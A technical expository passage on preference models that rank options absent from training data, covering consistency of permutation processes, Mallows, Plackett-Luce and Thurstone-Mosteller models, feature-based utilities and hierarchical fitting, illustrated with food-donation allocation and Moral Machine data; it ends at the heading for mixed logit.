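# Learning preference models that can rank options absent from their training data

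## The problem of ranking options nobody has compared

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts how a person or a population would rank a set of options. Researchers usually fit it to comparisons in which someone picked one of two options. Economists use such models to forecast which mode of transport commuters will take. AI companies fit them to people's judgments of chatbot answers, and some computer scientists have used them to base decisions that a machine must make quickly on many people's moral views.

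Most of the options that matter in these applications are missing from the training data. A transport planner wants a forecast for a railway that has not opened, and a chatbot writes sentences that nobody has read before. The model therefore has to use the preferences people revealed for some options to predict their preferences for others, which it can do only if something connects the two groups. The usual connection is a description in shared features, such as the cost and duration of a trip.

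Language models have made the problem larger. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score a language model's responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. The comparisons cover a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited range of prompts and responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the reward model has to generalise to unseen responses and prompts, and from the few people who judged the responses to the many who will use the system. A single reward model is often not robust enough to do this, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026).

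### A food donation and three voters

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and caterers with surplus food and finds volunteers to drive it to organisations such as food pantries. When dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often by convenience, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) describes a recommendation algorithm built with the nonprofit's staff, donors, recipients and volunteers. The hard part was balancing need against distance. Sending food where need is greatest can mean long drives, while sending it nearby favours wealthier areas, because many donors are there.

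In a simplified version of the decision, two numbers describe each recipient, its need and its distance from the donor. Three recipients could take today's load, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 0) and c = (3, 3). Each recipient is an alternative, meaning something people can choose or rank, and its pair of numbers is its feature vector. The option set is the finite set of alternatives available in the decision, here {a, b, c}.

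Three people, called voters here although they never cast a ballot, each use fixed weights to balance need against distance. Voter 1 has the weights (2, −0.5), so an alternative's utility for that voter is twice its need minus half its distance. Alternative c has a need of 3 and a distance of 3, so its utility for voter 1 is 2×3 − 0.5×3 = 4.5.

| Alternative (need, distance) | Voter 1: (2, −0.5) | Voter 2: (1, −0.8) | Voter 3: (0.2, −1) |
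|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | 3.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| b = (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| c = (3, 3) | 4.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Ranking | c, a, b | a, b, c | b, a, c |

The ratio of each voter's weights gives the extra distance that voter would accept in exchange for one more unit of need. This is 4 units for voter 1, 1.25 for voter 2, and 0.2 for voter 3.

A preference profile is the share of voters holding each possible ranking of a set of options. Three options allow six rankings, and in this profile three of those rankings are each held by a third of the voters and the others by none. The profile does not record which voters hold which ranking. Ten options allow 3,628,800 rankings, so in practice nobody writes out a large profile in full.

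These formulas give each voter a fixed ranking, but people's answers vary. Voter 2, whose utilities for a and b are as close as 1.2 and 1.0, may well choose differently on different days. A random utility model allows for this by treating each utility as a random draw centred on the formula's value and ranking the alternatives by the draws. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the draws are independent and normally distributed with variance one half. The difference between two draws then has variance one, so voter 2 picks a over b with probability Φ(0.2), about 58%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Voter 1, for whom the gap is 1.5, picks a over b about 93% of the time.

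A random utility model therefore assigns a probability to every ranking, so it has the same mathematical form as a preference profile: six non-negative numbers that add up to one. For a single voter, Noothigattu and colleagues interpret a ranking's probability as their confidence that the voter holds it, but for the population they interpret it as the fraction of voters who do.

### Why the scores have to come from features

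The simplest way to fit a model to comparisons is to give each item a number, like a chess rating, and adjust the numbers until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This works for a, b and c, but not for a fourth recipient added later. No recorded choice involves the new recipient, so its number doesn't affect how well the model fits, and 100 fits exactly as well as −100. A thousand more comparisons among a, b and c would give better estimates of their numbers but no information about the fourth.

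A function of features avoids this because every comparison helps estimate the same few unknowns. A linear formula has two unknowns per voter, the weights. When voter 1 picks c over b, the choice is evidence that two more units of need outweigh three more units of distance for that person, and this evidence applies to any other pair of recipients that differ in the same way. Once the weights are known, the formula can rank a recipient no voter has seen. A new recipient at (2, 1.2) gets a utility of 3.4 for voter 1, 1.04 for voter 2 and −0.8 for voter 3, which places it directly behind a in all three rankings.

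Machine-learning researchers call this task object ranking. *Analogy-Based Preference Learning with Kernels* (2019) defines it as using rankings of some sets of feature vectors to learn a function that can rank any such set. According to *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018), the usual method is to learn a utility function and sort options by score. This makes the predicted preferences transitive, so if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. It also makes them independent of context, so adding c never changes the order of a and b. Real people's preferences may not have these properties.

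Economists began using features to solve a practical problem. Around 1970, transport planners forecast traffic from total flows between zones of a city. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that it was very hard to get a relevant answer about a new rail system from those models. He proposed modelling individual travellers instead, and describing their options by attributes such as the number of blocks to a bus stop or the time spent waiting. A railway still under construction can be described in the same way, before it has any passengers.

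Reward models face the same choice between giving each response its own score and computing scores with a function. Halpern and colleagues note that the mathematics is cleaner in an idealised setting where every response can take an arbitrary score. A working reward model can generalise across prompts and responses only if it is a parametric function, one with a fixed form and adjustable numbers. That form may be wrong, and how much this matters depends on how far the new option lies from those in the training data.

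### Four kinds of novelty

In the easiest case, the options are familiar and only the set is new. For example, voters have compared a with b and b with c, and now all three are available. Ten known recipients can form 1,013 different sets of two or more, so most sets will be new even in a small town. A table that lists a score for each option handles this case as well as a function that computes the scores. The prediction relies on one assumption, that people who prefer a to b as a pair still do when c is also available.

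More often the option is new but resembles those in the record. Lee and colleagues showed participants 40 to 50 pairs of randomly generated recipients in a one-hour session, so practically every real organisation was new to the models they learned. Researchers use the convex hull to define when a new option lies within the range of the old ones. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recorded feature vectors. For a, b and c, it is the triangle with those corners. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines interpolation as the case where a new point falls inside the hull, and extrapolation as every other case.

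The recipient at (2, 1.2) lies inside the hull, the triangle with corners a, b and c, and its feature vector equals 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.2c. If utilities are linear, its utility for any voter is the same weighted average of that voter's utilities for a, b and c. A weighted average cannot be above the largest value or below the smallest, so no voter in the model can rank this recipient above all three others or below all three. This usefully limits how wrong the prediction can be if the linear form is right, but it also means the model cannot represent a person whose favourite is the middling recipient, with moderate need at a moderate distance.

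This limit does not apply outside the hull. A recipient at (3, 1) lies outside the triangle, though each number occurs separately in the record. The prediction is still easy to believe because the recipient is as needy as c and much closer, and as close as a and needier, so anyone who values need and dislikes distance would rank this recipient above both. The prediction for a recipient at (6, 10) is harder to believe. Voter 1's formula gives this recipient a utility of 7, well ahead of c, but this assumes that voter 1 would still accept four units of distance for each unit of need at more than three times the longest distance in the record. Someone who refuses to drive more than an hour could have given the same answers about a, b and c.

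In two dimensions, one can draw the hull of the training data and see whether a new option lies inside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* argues that above roughly 100 dimensions a new sample almost never does, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions most of a shape's volume is close to its boundary. Distinct points on a circle behave the same way, since none lies inside the hull of the others. The food-donation models used eight factors, few enough for the distinction between inside and outside to be useful. Text takes far more numbers to describe, so new examples normally fall outside the hull, and this is little evidence that a particular prediction is bad. The quality of the prediction depends on how well the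 assumed form of the function holds there.

The hardest case is an option that differs in a feature nobody recorded. Every voter's model gives two recipients with the same feature vector the same utility, however else they differ, and more comparisons in the same format won't separate them. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Lee and colleagues left out the type of organisation and its address because these could hint at the race, gender or age of the people served and invite biased answers. This choice is defensible, but it means the model can't directly distinguish an animal shelter, where one of their participants worked, from a food pantry with the same eight feature values.

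Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The site records who would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It does not record the probability or severity of harm, an omission the researchers did not choose. An option that carries a one-in-ten risk of a broken leg therefore has no feature vector of its own, and the model can rank it only if it is encoded as a different option.

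### From comparisons to a decision

Even a perfect model of each voter would leave the donation undecided, since the three voters have three different favourites. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a four-step procedure for reaching a decision. First, they collect data by asking each voter to compare pairs of alternatives, perhaps a few dozen. Second, they use the answers to learn a model of each voter's preferences over all possible alternatives. Third, they combine the individual models into a single summary model. The last step, aggregation, happens at runtime, when there is a particular set of options to choose from. The summary model produces a preference profile for that set, and a voting rule, which is a function from a preference profile to one or more winning alternatives, picks the outcome.

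Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without producing a specification that a programmer could use, so Noothigattu and colleagues decide moral questions by aggregating opinions instead. They do this only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter. In an earlier position paper, Greene and colleagues raised the possibility of treating ethical principles as the preferences of a dummy agent, which could vote alongside people.

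The summarisation step makes decisions faster. A self-driving car with failed brakes has only a split second to act, which is too little time to consult the models of 1.3 million Moral Machine users. A decision about a food donation can take a minute, so Lee and colleagues skip the step: each participant's own model ranks all the recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings directly. *Social Choice and AI*, a set of lecture slides by Procaccia (2026), also omits summarisation and teaches the framework in three steps: data collection, learning and aggregation.

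A learned preference model must handle option sets that its designers cannot list. A passenger's age can take any value on a continuous scale, so a self-driving car might face infinitely many scenarios, although it will only choose among a handful at a time. Standard random utility models start from a fixed, finite list of alternatives, so Noothigattu and colleagues needed a more general rule, which they called a permutation process. It assigns a probability distribution over rankings to every finite option set.

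## One model for every option set

Let X be the set of all possible alternatives. A permutation process Π assigns to each finite set A of alternatives from X a distribution Π(A) over the rankings of A. The definition doesn't require the distributions for different sets to be related. A process could rank a above b with probability 0.9 when only those two are available, and 0.1 when c is available too. For ten recipients, a process could amount to 1,013 unrelated models, one for each subset of two or more recipients, and we couldn't use answers about one subset to predict rankings of another.

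Consistency is the property that connects them. Take a set A and a smaller set B inside it. Delete the extra alternatives from every ranking of A, and add up the probabilities of rankings that have become identical. The result must be the distribution for B. In symbols, for every ranking σ′ of B,

Π(B)(σ′) = Σ Π(A)(σ),

where the sum runs over the rankings σ of A that place the members of B in the order σ′. Statisticians call this marginalisation. Here it is for three recipients, with c as the extra alternative.

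| Ranking of {a, b, c} | Probability | Ranking without c |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8/21 | a, b |
| a, c, b | 4/21 | a, b |
| b, a, c | 4/21 | b, a |
| b, c, a | 2/21 | b, a |
| c, a, b | 2/21 | a, b |
| c, b, a | 1/21 | b, a |

Removing c turns three of the six rankings into "a, b", and their probabilities add up to 14/21, or two thirds. A consistent process with these probabilities must therefore rank a above b two thirds of the time when c is unavailable. The same calculation gives 16/21 for a above c and 14/21 for b above c.

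The three pairwise probabilities do not determine the six ranking probabilities. Moving 1/21 from "a, c, b" to "a, b, c", and another 1/21 from "b, c, a" to "c, b, a", changes four of the ranking probabilities and none of the pairwise ones. In *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016) explain that, in general, the distribution for a large set determines the distributions for its subsets, while a subset's distribution only constrains that of the larger set. They call consistency the fundamental assumption of the ranking literature because it lets a statistician treat every answer about a few items as partial information about one complete ranking.

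Sensible models can break this consistency assumption. In *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, Jiang and Nicholls (2024) study the order in which bishops witnessed English royal documents in the early twelfth century. They assume a hierarchy that may leave some pairs of bishops unordered, and treat every list that respects the hierarchy among those present as equally likely. Suppose bishop a outranks b, and c has no fixed relation to either. When all three are present, a precedes c in two of the three permitted lists. When b is absent, a precedes c only half the time. Adding a subordinate of a therefore makes a more likely to precede c, which is plausible for a queue but inconsistent. Jiang and Nicholls do require the hierarchy itself to be consistent, because they hold that one bishop's relation to another should not depend on who else exists.

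Consistency also means that adding an option can never raise the probability that an existing one comes first. Economists call this property regularity, and real choices sometimes violate it. In the example, deleting c leaves a first in every ranking that already started with a, and it turns "c, a, b" into "a, b". The probability that a comes first therefore rises from 12/21 to 14/21.

Consistency also limits pairwise predictions. No single ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so in a consistent process the probabilities of those three events add up to at most 2. A model that predicts 0.8 for each is therefore inconsistent. Predictions of 0.6 each are consistent, so majority preferences can still form a cycle.

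### Sorting random utilities

The easiest way to get a consistent process is to draw a random utility for each alternative and sort the alternatives by utility. Deleting c does not change the draws for a and b, so their order stays the same. The utilities may be correlated, as long as the joint distribution of the utilities of a and b does not depend on which other alternatives are available. Independent normal draws of equal variance give the Thurstone-Mosteller process, and independent Gumbel draws of equal scale give the Plackett-Luce process.

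Conversely, sorting random utilities can reproduce any consistent process. Noothigattu and colleagues call this an adaptation of folklore results, and Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, credit the representation to Marden. When X is countable, meaning its members can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the proof has two steps.

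The first step uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard tool for building random processes. For example, a randomly varying temperature can be defined by giving the joint distribution of the temperatures at every finite list of times, provided that dropping times from a longer list always gives the distribution for the shorter one. The theorem then supplies a single random process covering all times. For rankings, the random quantities are the answers to all questions of the form "is x above y?". Any finite set of these questions involves finitely many alternatives, so Π gives the joint distribution of the answers, and consistency satisfies the theorem's condition. The result is a random ranking of all of X.

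The second step turns that ranking into numbers by giving each alternative x a utility equal to the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which x ranks above xₙ. If x ranks above y, then x also ranks above everything below y, so its sum contains every term in y's sum plus the term for y itself, and is strictly larger. Sorting by utility therefore recovers the ranking.

Noothigattu and colleagues informally state the result for any X of size at most ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but as stated this is too broad. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) sets out Debreu's theorem, by which an ordering of an uncountable set has a utility function only if some countable subset is dense in the order. Some orderings have no such subset, and *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) constructs such an ordering on the non-zero real numbers.

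A simpler case is a food donation voter who always picks the neediest recipient and, when two are equally needy, the nearer one. This voter ranks every finite set with certainty, and the rankings are consistent. But no utility function can represent them if need can take uncountably many values and there is one near recipient and one far one at each value. The utilities of each such pair would mark out an interval, and intervals for different levels of need could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a rational number that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are only countably many rational numbers. Making the utilities random does not help, because squeezing them into a bounded range and averaging them would produce an ordinary utility function for the same voter. Noothigattu and colleagues also allow ties, which a fixed rule then breaks. A rule that favours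 the nearer recipient would work for this voter but fail for another who prefers the farther one.

None of this matters much in practice. A computer stores features to a finite number of digits, so it can represent only countably many alternatives, and the usual models start from utilities anyway.

### A model that fails the test

The Mallows model is the best-known model for ranking a fixed list without starting from utilities. It has a central order and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. A ranking's probability is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central order. With φ = 0 only the central order occurs, and with φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) gives the exact probability for m items as φᵈ divided by (1 + φ)(1 + φ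 + φ²)…(1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹).

The six probabilities in the table come from a Mallows model with central order a, b, c and φ = 1/2. A Mallows model for just two items, with the same φ, puts them in their central order with probability 1/(1 + φ), or two thirds. This matches the marginal probabilities for {a, b} and {b, c}, but not for {a, c}, where deleting b gave 16/21, about 76%. A process that assigned every set a Mallows model with the same φ would therefore be inconsistent.

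The pairs that agree are neighbours in the central order, which fits a more general result. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) cites a result of Liu and Moitra that restricting a Mallows model to a consecutive block of its central order gives a Mallows model with the same dispersion. If the remaining items have gaps between them in the central order, changing φ does not always remove the mismatch. Suppose we add a fourth item d after c and then delete c. The probability of ranking a above b is still 2/3, which requires φ = 1/2 in a Mallows model. That model would also rank b above d with probability 2/3, because they are now neighbours, but the true probability is 16/21. The distribution on {a, b, d} is therefore not a Mallows model for any φ.

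So a Mallows model can take new items, but only at the ends of its ranking. *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation* (2013) notes that versions exist for infinite lists, and *Arrangements of Consecutive Numbers in Mallows Permutations* (2026) uses one whose restriction to the first k items is always an ordinary Mallows model. This is enough if every new item is worse than all the old ones. But a new recipient may well belong in the middle, and inserting it there while keeping φ fixed raises the predicted preference for its upper neighbour over its lower one from 67% to 76%, although nobody's opinion of them has changed.

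To measure the effect on larger sets, Boehmer and colleagues generated profiles of 100 rankings over 200 alternatives, deleted alternatives at random until between 20 and 200 remained, and counted how many rankings put the most popular remaining alternative first. They then generated fresh profiles of the same sizes. With φ fixed, the two procedures gave very different counts, because the alternatives left after random deletion are mostly far apart in the central order and swap places less often than the same number of adjacent alternatives would. A researcher who estimates φ on 20 items should therefore not reuse it for 200. A normalised variant, which fixes the expected share of swapped pairs instead of φ, is only approximately consistent, but it gave nearly identical counts both ways and matched the real rankings in their study better.

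The Plackett-Luce model avoids this problem. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out that restricting it to a subset gives another Plackett-Luce model in which every remaining item keeps its old parameter. This also saves computation. Sibony and colleagues note that naive marginalisation from n items to k takes n!/k! operations, which is infeasible for a catalogue of 10,000 items.

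### Consistency and the Luce choice axiom

Noothigattu and colleagues describe consistency as "closely related" to the Luce choice axiom, and readers often take the two to be the same. The axiom is about first choices. Write P(x, A) for the probability that x comes first among the alternatives in A, and assume that no choice is certain. The axiom says that for any B inside A and any x in B,

P(x, A) = P(B, A) × P(x, B),

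where P(B, A) is the probability that the first choice from A lies somewhere in B. People behave as if they first settled on the group B and then chose within it as though the rest had never been available. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for y removes P(B, A) and leaves the odds of x against y, which must be the same in A as in B. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each alternative has a fixed positive weight, and its probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the set.

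Consistency is a much weaker requirement than the Luce axiom. In the food example, each recipient is one voter's favourite, so the odds of a against b are even. If c is removed, voter 1 switches to a, their second choice, and the odds rise to two to one. The smaller profile is exactly the larger one with c deleted, so consistency holds. The Luce axiom fails because it would require c's supporters to divide equally between a and b.

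A model of a whole population has to average over the choice probabilities of different people. Averaging consistent processes gives another consistent process, because the marginalisation formula only adds probabilities. But when each person satisfies the Luce axiom, the population average usually violates it. A violation in data pooled from many people is therefore no evidence against consistency, or even against the axiom holding for each person separately.

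The axiom also doesn't specify how to fill second and third place. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) classes Plackett-Luce as a multistage model, meaning one that fills a ranking one position at a time. The Plackett-Luce process applies the Luce rule to the whole set for first place, then to the remaining options for second place, and so on. It is consistent and satisfies the Luce axiom. The Thurstone-Mosteller process is also consistent, but it generally violates the axiom when there are three or more alternatives.

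### Lists with no known end

Plackett-Luce models can also cover infinitely many items, each with a positive weight. *Bayesian nonparametric models for ranked data* (Caron and Teh, 2012) uses such a model for the *New York Times* bestseller lists, where books that have never appeared before keep arriving. The model works like a race in which items with larger weights tend to finish sooner, and the first m to finish make up the list.

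The model has to divide by the total weight, so that total must be finite. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, explain that infinitely many independent, positive weights would add up to infinity if they didn't depend on how the items were numbered. Both papers instead use a gamma process, in which the density of items with weight w is αe^(−τw)/w. This density grows so fast near zero that there are infinitely many items. Their expected total weight is still finite, because multiplying the density by w cancels the 1/w, and integrating the result gives α/τ. The model therefore has a few heavy items and infinitely many with almost no weight.

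Once fitted to some lists, the model has a weight for each item that has appeared and one combined weight for all the others. The probability that the next list ranks an item that has not appeared before first is the combined weight divided by the total weight. When each list names a single item, this probability is α/(α + n) after n lists, so with α = 2 it falls to 10% after 18 lists. Caron and Teh fitted a version whose weights change over time to 200 weeks of top-20 lists, in which 916 hardcover novels and 249 paperback nonfiction titles appeared. They had to leave each book out of the calculation until its first appearance, because bestsellers often enter near the top and then decline, while the model's weights change gradually.

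This model cannot predict which new item will succeed. Each item has a location in an abstract space, which could be a space of features, but the locations are independent of the weights. The probability that an item exists at any particular point chosen in advance is also zero, so the model cannot rank two unseen feature vectors.

Caron and colleagues applied a version of the model with several groups of people to the degree choices of 53,757 applicants to Irish colleges in 2000. Applicants could rank up to ten of 533 programmes, and colleges often added new ones after publishing the list. The groups differed mainly in the subjects and college locations they preferred, so these features mattered to applicants. But the model's weights do not depend on subject or location, so it makes the same prediction for a new medical degree in Dublin as for a new arts degree in Cork.

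## Utility models that reach new options through features

The college model would make different predictions for the two new degrees if each programme's weight depended on its subject and location. The Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce processes allow this because they give every alternative x a typical utility μ(x), which can be a function of its features. Both add random noise to this utility, with the same distribution for every alternative.

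### Normal noise and Gumbel noise

In the Thurstone-Mosteller process, the utilities are independent and normal, with mean μ(x) and variance one half, so

P(x above y) = Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)).

The Plackett-Luce process uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. When its scale is 1, a utility falls below u with probability exp(−e^(−(u − μ(x)))), where μ(x) is the peak of the curve. The mean lies 0.577 higher for every alternative, and this constant cancels in comparisons. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

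P(x above y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ(x) − μ(y)))).

The Plackett-Luce process also has a simple formula for a whole ranking. Write w(x) for e^(μ(x)), the weight of x. Then

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = w(x₁)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ)) × w(x₂)/(w(x₂) + … + w(xₘ)) × … × w(xₘ₋₁)/(w(xₘ₋₁) + w(xₘ)).

To see why, we can treat e^(−U) as the finishing time of an option with utility U, so that the option with the highest utility finishes first. If U has a Gumbel distribution, this time has an exponential distribution with rate w(x), and each option finishes first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Exponential times have no memory, so once the first option has finished, the others are in the same position as at the start of a new race. Each factor in the formula is the probability of winning one of these races.

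With normal noise, the probability of a ranking has no such formula. It is an integral over all m utilities, which Noothigattu and colleagues estimate by drawing the utilities many times and counting how often each ranking results. Fioravanti and colleagues allow independent utilities from a family of distributions that includes the Poisson and gamma.

Utility has no natural unit, so its size matters only relative to the noise. The difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1 in the Thurstone-Mosteller process and about 1.81 in the Plackett-Luce process with scale 1. The same values of μ therefore give less decisive predictions under Plackett-Luce, and fitting Plackett-Luce to the same answers gives larger values. After this adjustment, the two processes make similar predictions, except when one option is much better than the other.

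### A recipient added after the model is fitted

The simplest way to connect μ to features is the linear formula from the food example, μ(x) = β·x. Here β = (1.067, −0.767), the average of the three voters' weights for need and distance. The table applies the Plackett-Luce process to a, b and c, then adds a recipient d = (2, 0.5) that nobody has compared with anything.

| Recipient | β·x | Weight e^(β·x) | First place among a, b, c | First place once d is added |
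|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | 1.37 | 3.92 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| b = (1, 0) | 1.07 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| c = (3, 3) | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| d = (2, 0.5) | 1.75 | 5.75 | – | 0.38 |

Before d arrives, the ranking "a, b, c" has probability 0.42 × 2.91/(2.91 + 2.46), or about 0.23. It is the most likely of the six possible rankings, but the least likely, "c, b, a", still has probability 0.11 because, with these weights, the noise is large compared with the gaps between recipients.

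The model can rank d without new comparisons or refitting. Option d is as needy as a and half a unit closer, which adds 0.5 × 0.767 = 0.38 to its utility. The model ranks d above a with probability 59% under Plackett-Luce and 65% under Thurstone-Mosteller. Under Plackett-Luce, adding d reduces the chance of coming first by the same proportion, 38%, for a, b and c, although d closely resembles a and hardly resembles c. This equal proportional loss becomes implausible when the new option nearly duplicates an existing one.

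### Fitting the weights

Suppose a voter has answered n comparisons, choosing Xⱼ over Zⱼ in the j-th. Maximum-likelihood estimation looks for the β that gives these answers the highest probability. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the answers are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two options' feature vectors, so a feature with the same value in both cancels, as would any constant added to every utility.

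The sum is easy to maximise because log Φ is concave, meaning that its slope decreases as the gap grows. The value of log Φ is −3.78 at a gap of −2, −0.69 at 0 and −0.02 at 2. Changing β so that a badly mispredicted answer becomes a toss-up therefore adds 3.09 to the sum, while turning a toss-up into a confident correct prediction adds only 0.67. Each gap is linear in β, so each term is concave in β, and so is the sum. A concave function has no peaks below its maximum, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on one. Noothigattu and colleagues could therefore fit a separate model for each of 1.3 million Moral Machine users.

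The same argument works for Bradley-Terry, with the logistic function in place of Φ. The two likelihoods differ most in how heavily they penalize surprising answers. For these answers, the penalty grows with the square of the utility gap under normal noise (Thurstone-Mosteller), but only in proportion to the gap under Gumbel noise (Bradley-Terry). A careless click on an obviously worse option therefore shifts the Thurstone-Mosteller estimate more.

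The log-likelihood can be concave and still have no maximum at finite weights. Suppose voter 2 chooses a over b, a over c and b over c, as their true weights (1, −0.8) would suggest. Those weights give the three answers a joint probability of 28%. Doubling both weights raises it to 46%, and scaling them up further brings it as close to 100% as we like. The three answers are consistent with one another, so they contain no evidence of noise, and maximum likelihood estimation increases the weights without limit.

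When a voter answers only a few comparisons, some weight vector β is likely to agree with every answer, and the likelihood then has no finite maximum. The Moral Machine data contain about 14 comparisons per voter, and the model has 23 features. If the difference vectors of a voter's comparisons are linearly independent, such a β exists however erratic the answers are. Keeping the weights finite then requires something besides that voter's answers, such as a penalty on large weights or information about other people.

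### How many comparisons are enough

Noothigattu and colleagues used simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, to measure how quickly the estimates improve. They gave each of 20 voters ten weights, drawn from a normal distribution around a shared average. Each voter compared random pairs of alternatives, with normally distributed noise in the utilities. They fitted a model to each voter's answers and used these models to predict which of five alternatives would win a Borda count, the voting rule that scores an alternative by how many others each voter ranks below it. They counted how often the predicted winner matched the one computed from the true weights in 100 test decisions, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

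| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| The same with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| The same with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| The same with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

With five alternatives, a random guess would match 20% of the time, so 30 answers per voter already give results well above chance. Doubling the number of features lowers the match rate by about ten percentage points at 30 comparisons and four at 100, because the same answers have to determine twice as many weights. Doubling the number of voters raises the match rate even when each voter answers the same number of questions, because errors in individual models partly cancel when the group votes. These figures therefore overstate how accurately the method predicts any one person's preferences.

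The simulations are also favourable to the model because the voters in them have the linear utilities and normal noise it assumes. The only source of error is therefore the limited number of answers. Real voters' choices may also depend on features the model lacks. For the Moral Machine, with 14 comparisons per voter and 23 features, Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the data may not be enough for truly accurate models of individual voters.

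### Learning about one voter from the others

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fit a hierarchical model to all the voters together. They assume that each person's weights come from a multivariate normal distribution shared by a group, such as a country. They estimate the group's average weights, how much people vary around those averages, and each person's own weights at the same time.

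The estimate of a voter's weight on a feature falls between the group's average and the value suggested by the voter's own answers. Suppose the group's average weight on need is 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new voter's few answers suggest a weight of 2, with a standard error of 1. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its variance, so the group's counts four times as much as the voter's, and the combined estimate is 1.26. With 16 times as many answers, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the estimate rises to 1.81. For a voter who has given no answers, the estimate is the group average.

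The shared distribution also includes correlations between weights. Kim and colleagues give the example of a culture that values infants highly and is therefore likely to value pregnancy too. A voter's answer about a baby then changes the prediction for a pregnant woman, even if that voter has never faced a choice involving one.

Kim and colleagues' choice of features also helps their model predict judgments about new options. The Moral Machine has twenty kinds of character, and if each had a separate weight, judgments about male doctors would not help predict judgments about female doctors. Kim and colleagues instead convert the characters and traffic conditions, 24 numbers in all, into 18 more abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor", so judgments about other women and about male doctors help predict how people will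 treat her.

To test the model, they randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed a session of 13 dilemmas. From these they took samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people, trained on each person's first eight judgments, and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones:

- one set of weights on the original characters, shared by everyone;
- one set of weights on the abstract features, shared by everyone;
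- separate weights for each person, with no connection between people.

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, although each person supplied only eight judgments. Both shared models also improved, and the one using abstract features did better than the one using the original characters. The separate models did not improve, since a new respondent adds nothing to the estimates for the others. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the shared models to its individual weights, and its advantage over the separate models to the group distribution.

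Response times provide a check that doesn't depend on the answers. Among 1,727 American respondents, dilemmas took longer to answer when the model's predicted probability was close to 50%, as one would expect if the estimated gaps in utility correspond to how hard people find the choices.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) rebuilt the model for a German virtual-reality study in which 201 participants repeatedly had to choose which lane to drive in. The hierarchical model reached 82% accuracy on decisions left out of the fit and outperformed a version without the group structure. Sivill then used each participant's answers to general questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, to move the centre of that person's distribution halfway towards their stated beliefs. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, but varied considerably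 with the choice of test data.

Sivill found that results depend on the assumption that people share a distribution. Accuracy improved when the model allowed people to differ more from the group average than Kim and colleagues had expected. Sivill also applied the method to a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, which required new features. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the fitting algorithm did not converge.

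The hierarchical model assumes that people's weights are normally distributed. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) tested it on simulated populations with the same average weights but different degrees of skew. Given the true averages and correlations, the hierarchical model predicted better than separate fitting in every population, even when the weights were far from normal, so an inaccurate assumption about other people was better than none. A neural network trained on 2,000 simulated participants did better still when the weights were skewed, although it made the same prediction for every participant. Giving the network eight of a participant's own answers had no significant effect, so with that few answers, most of what it could predict came from the population.

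### Mixed logit

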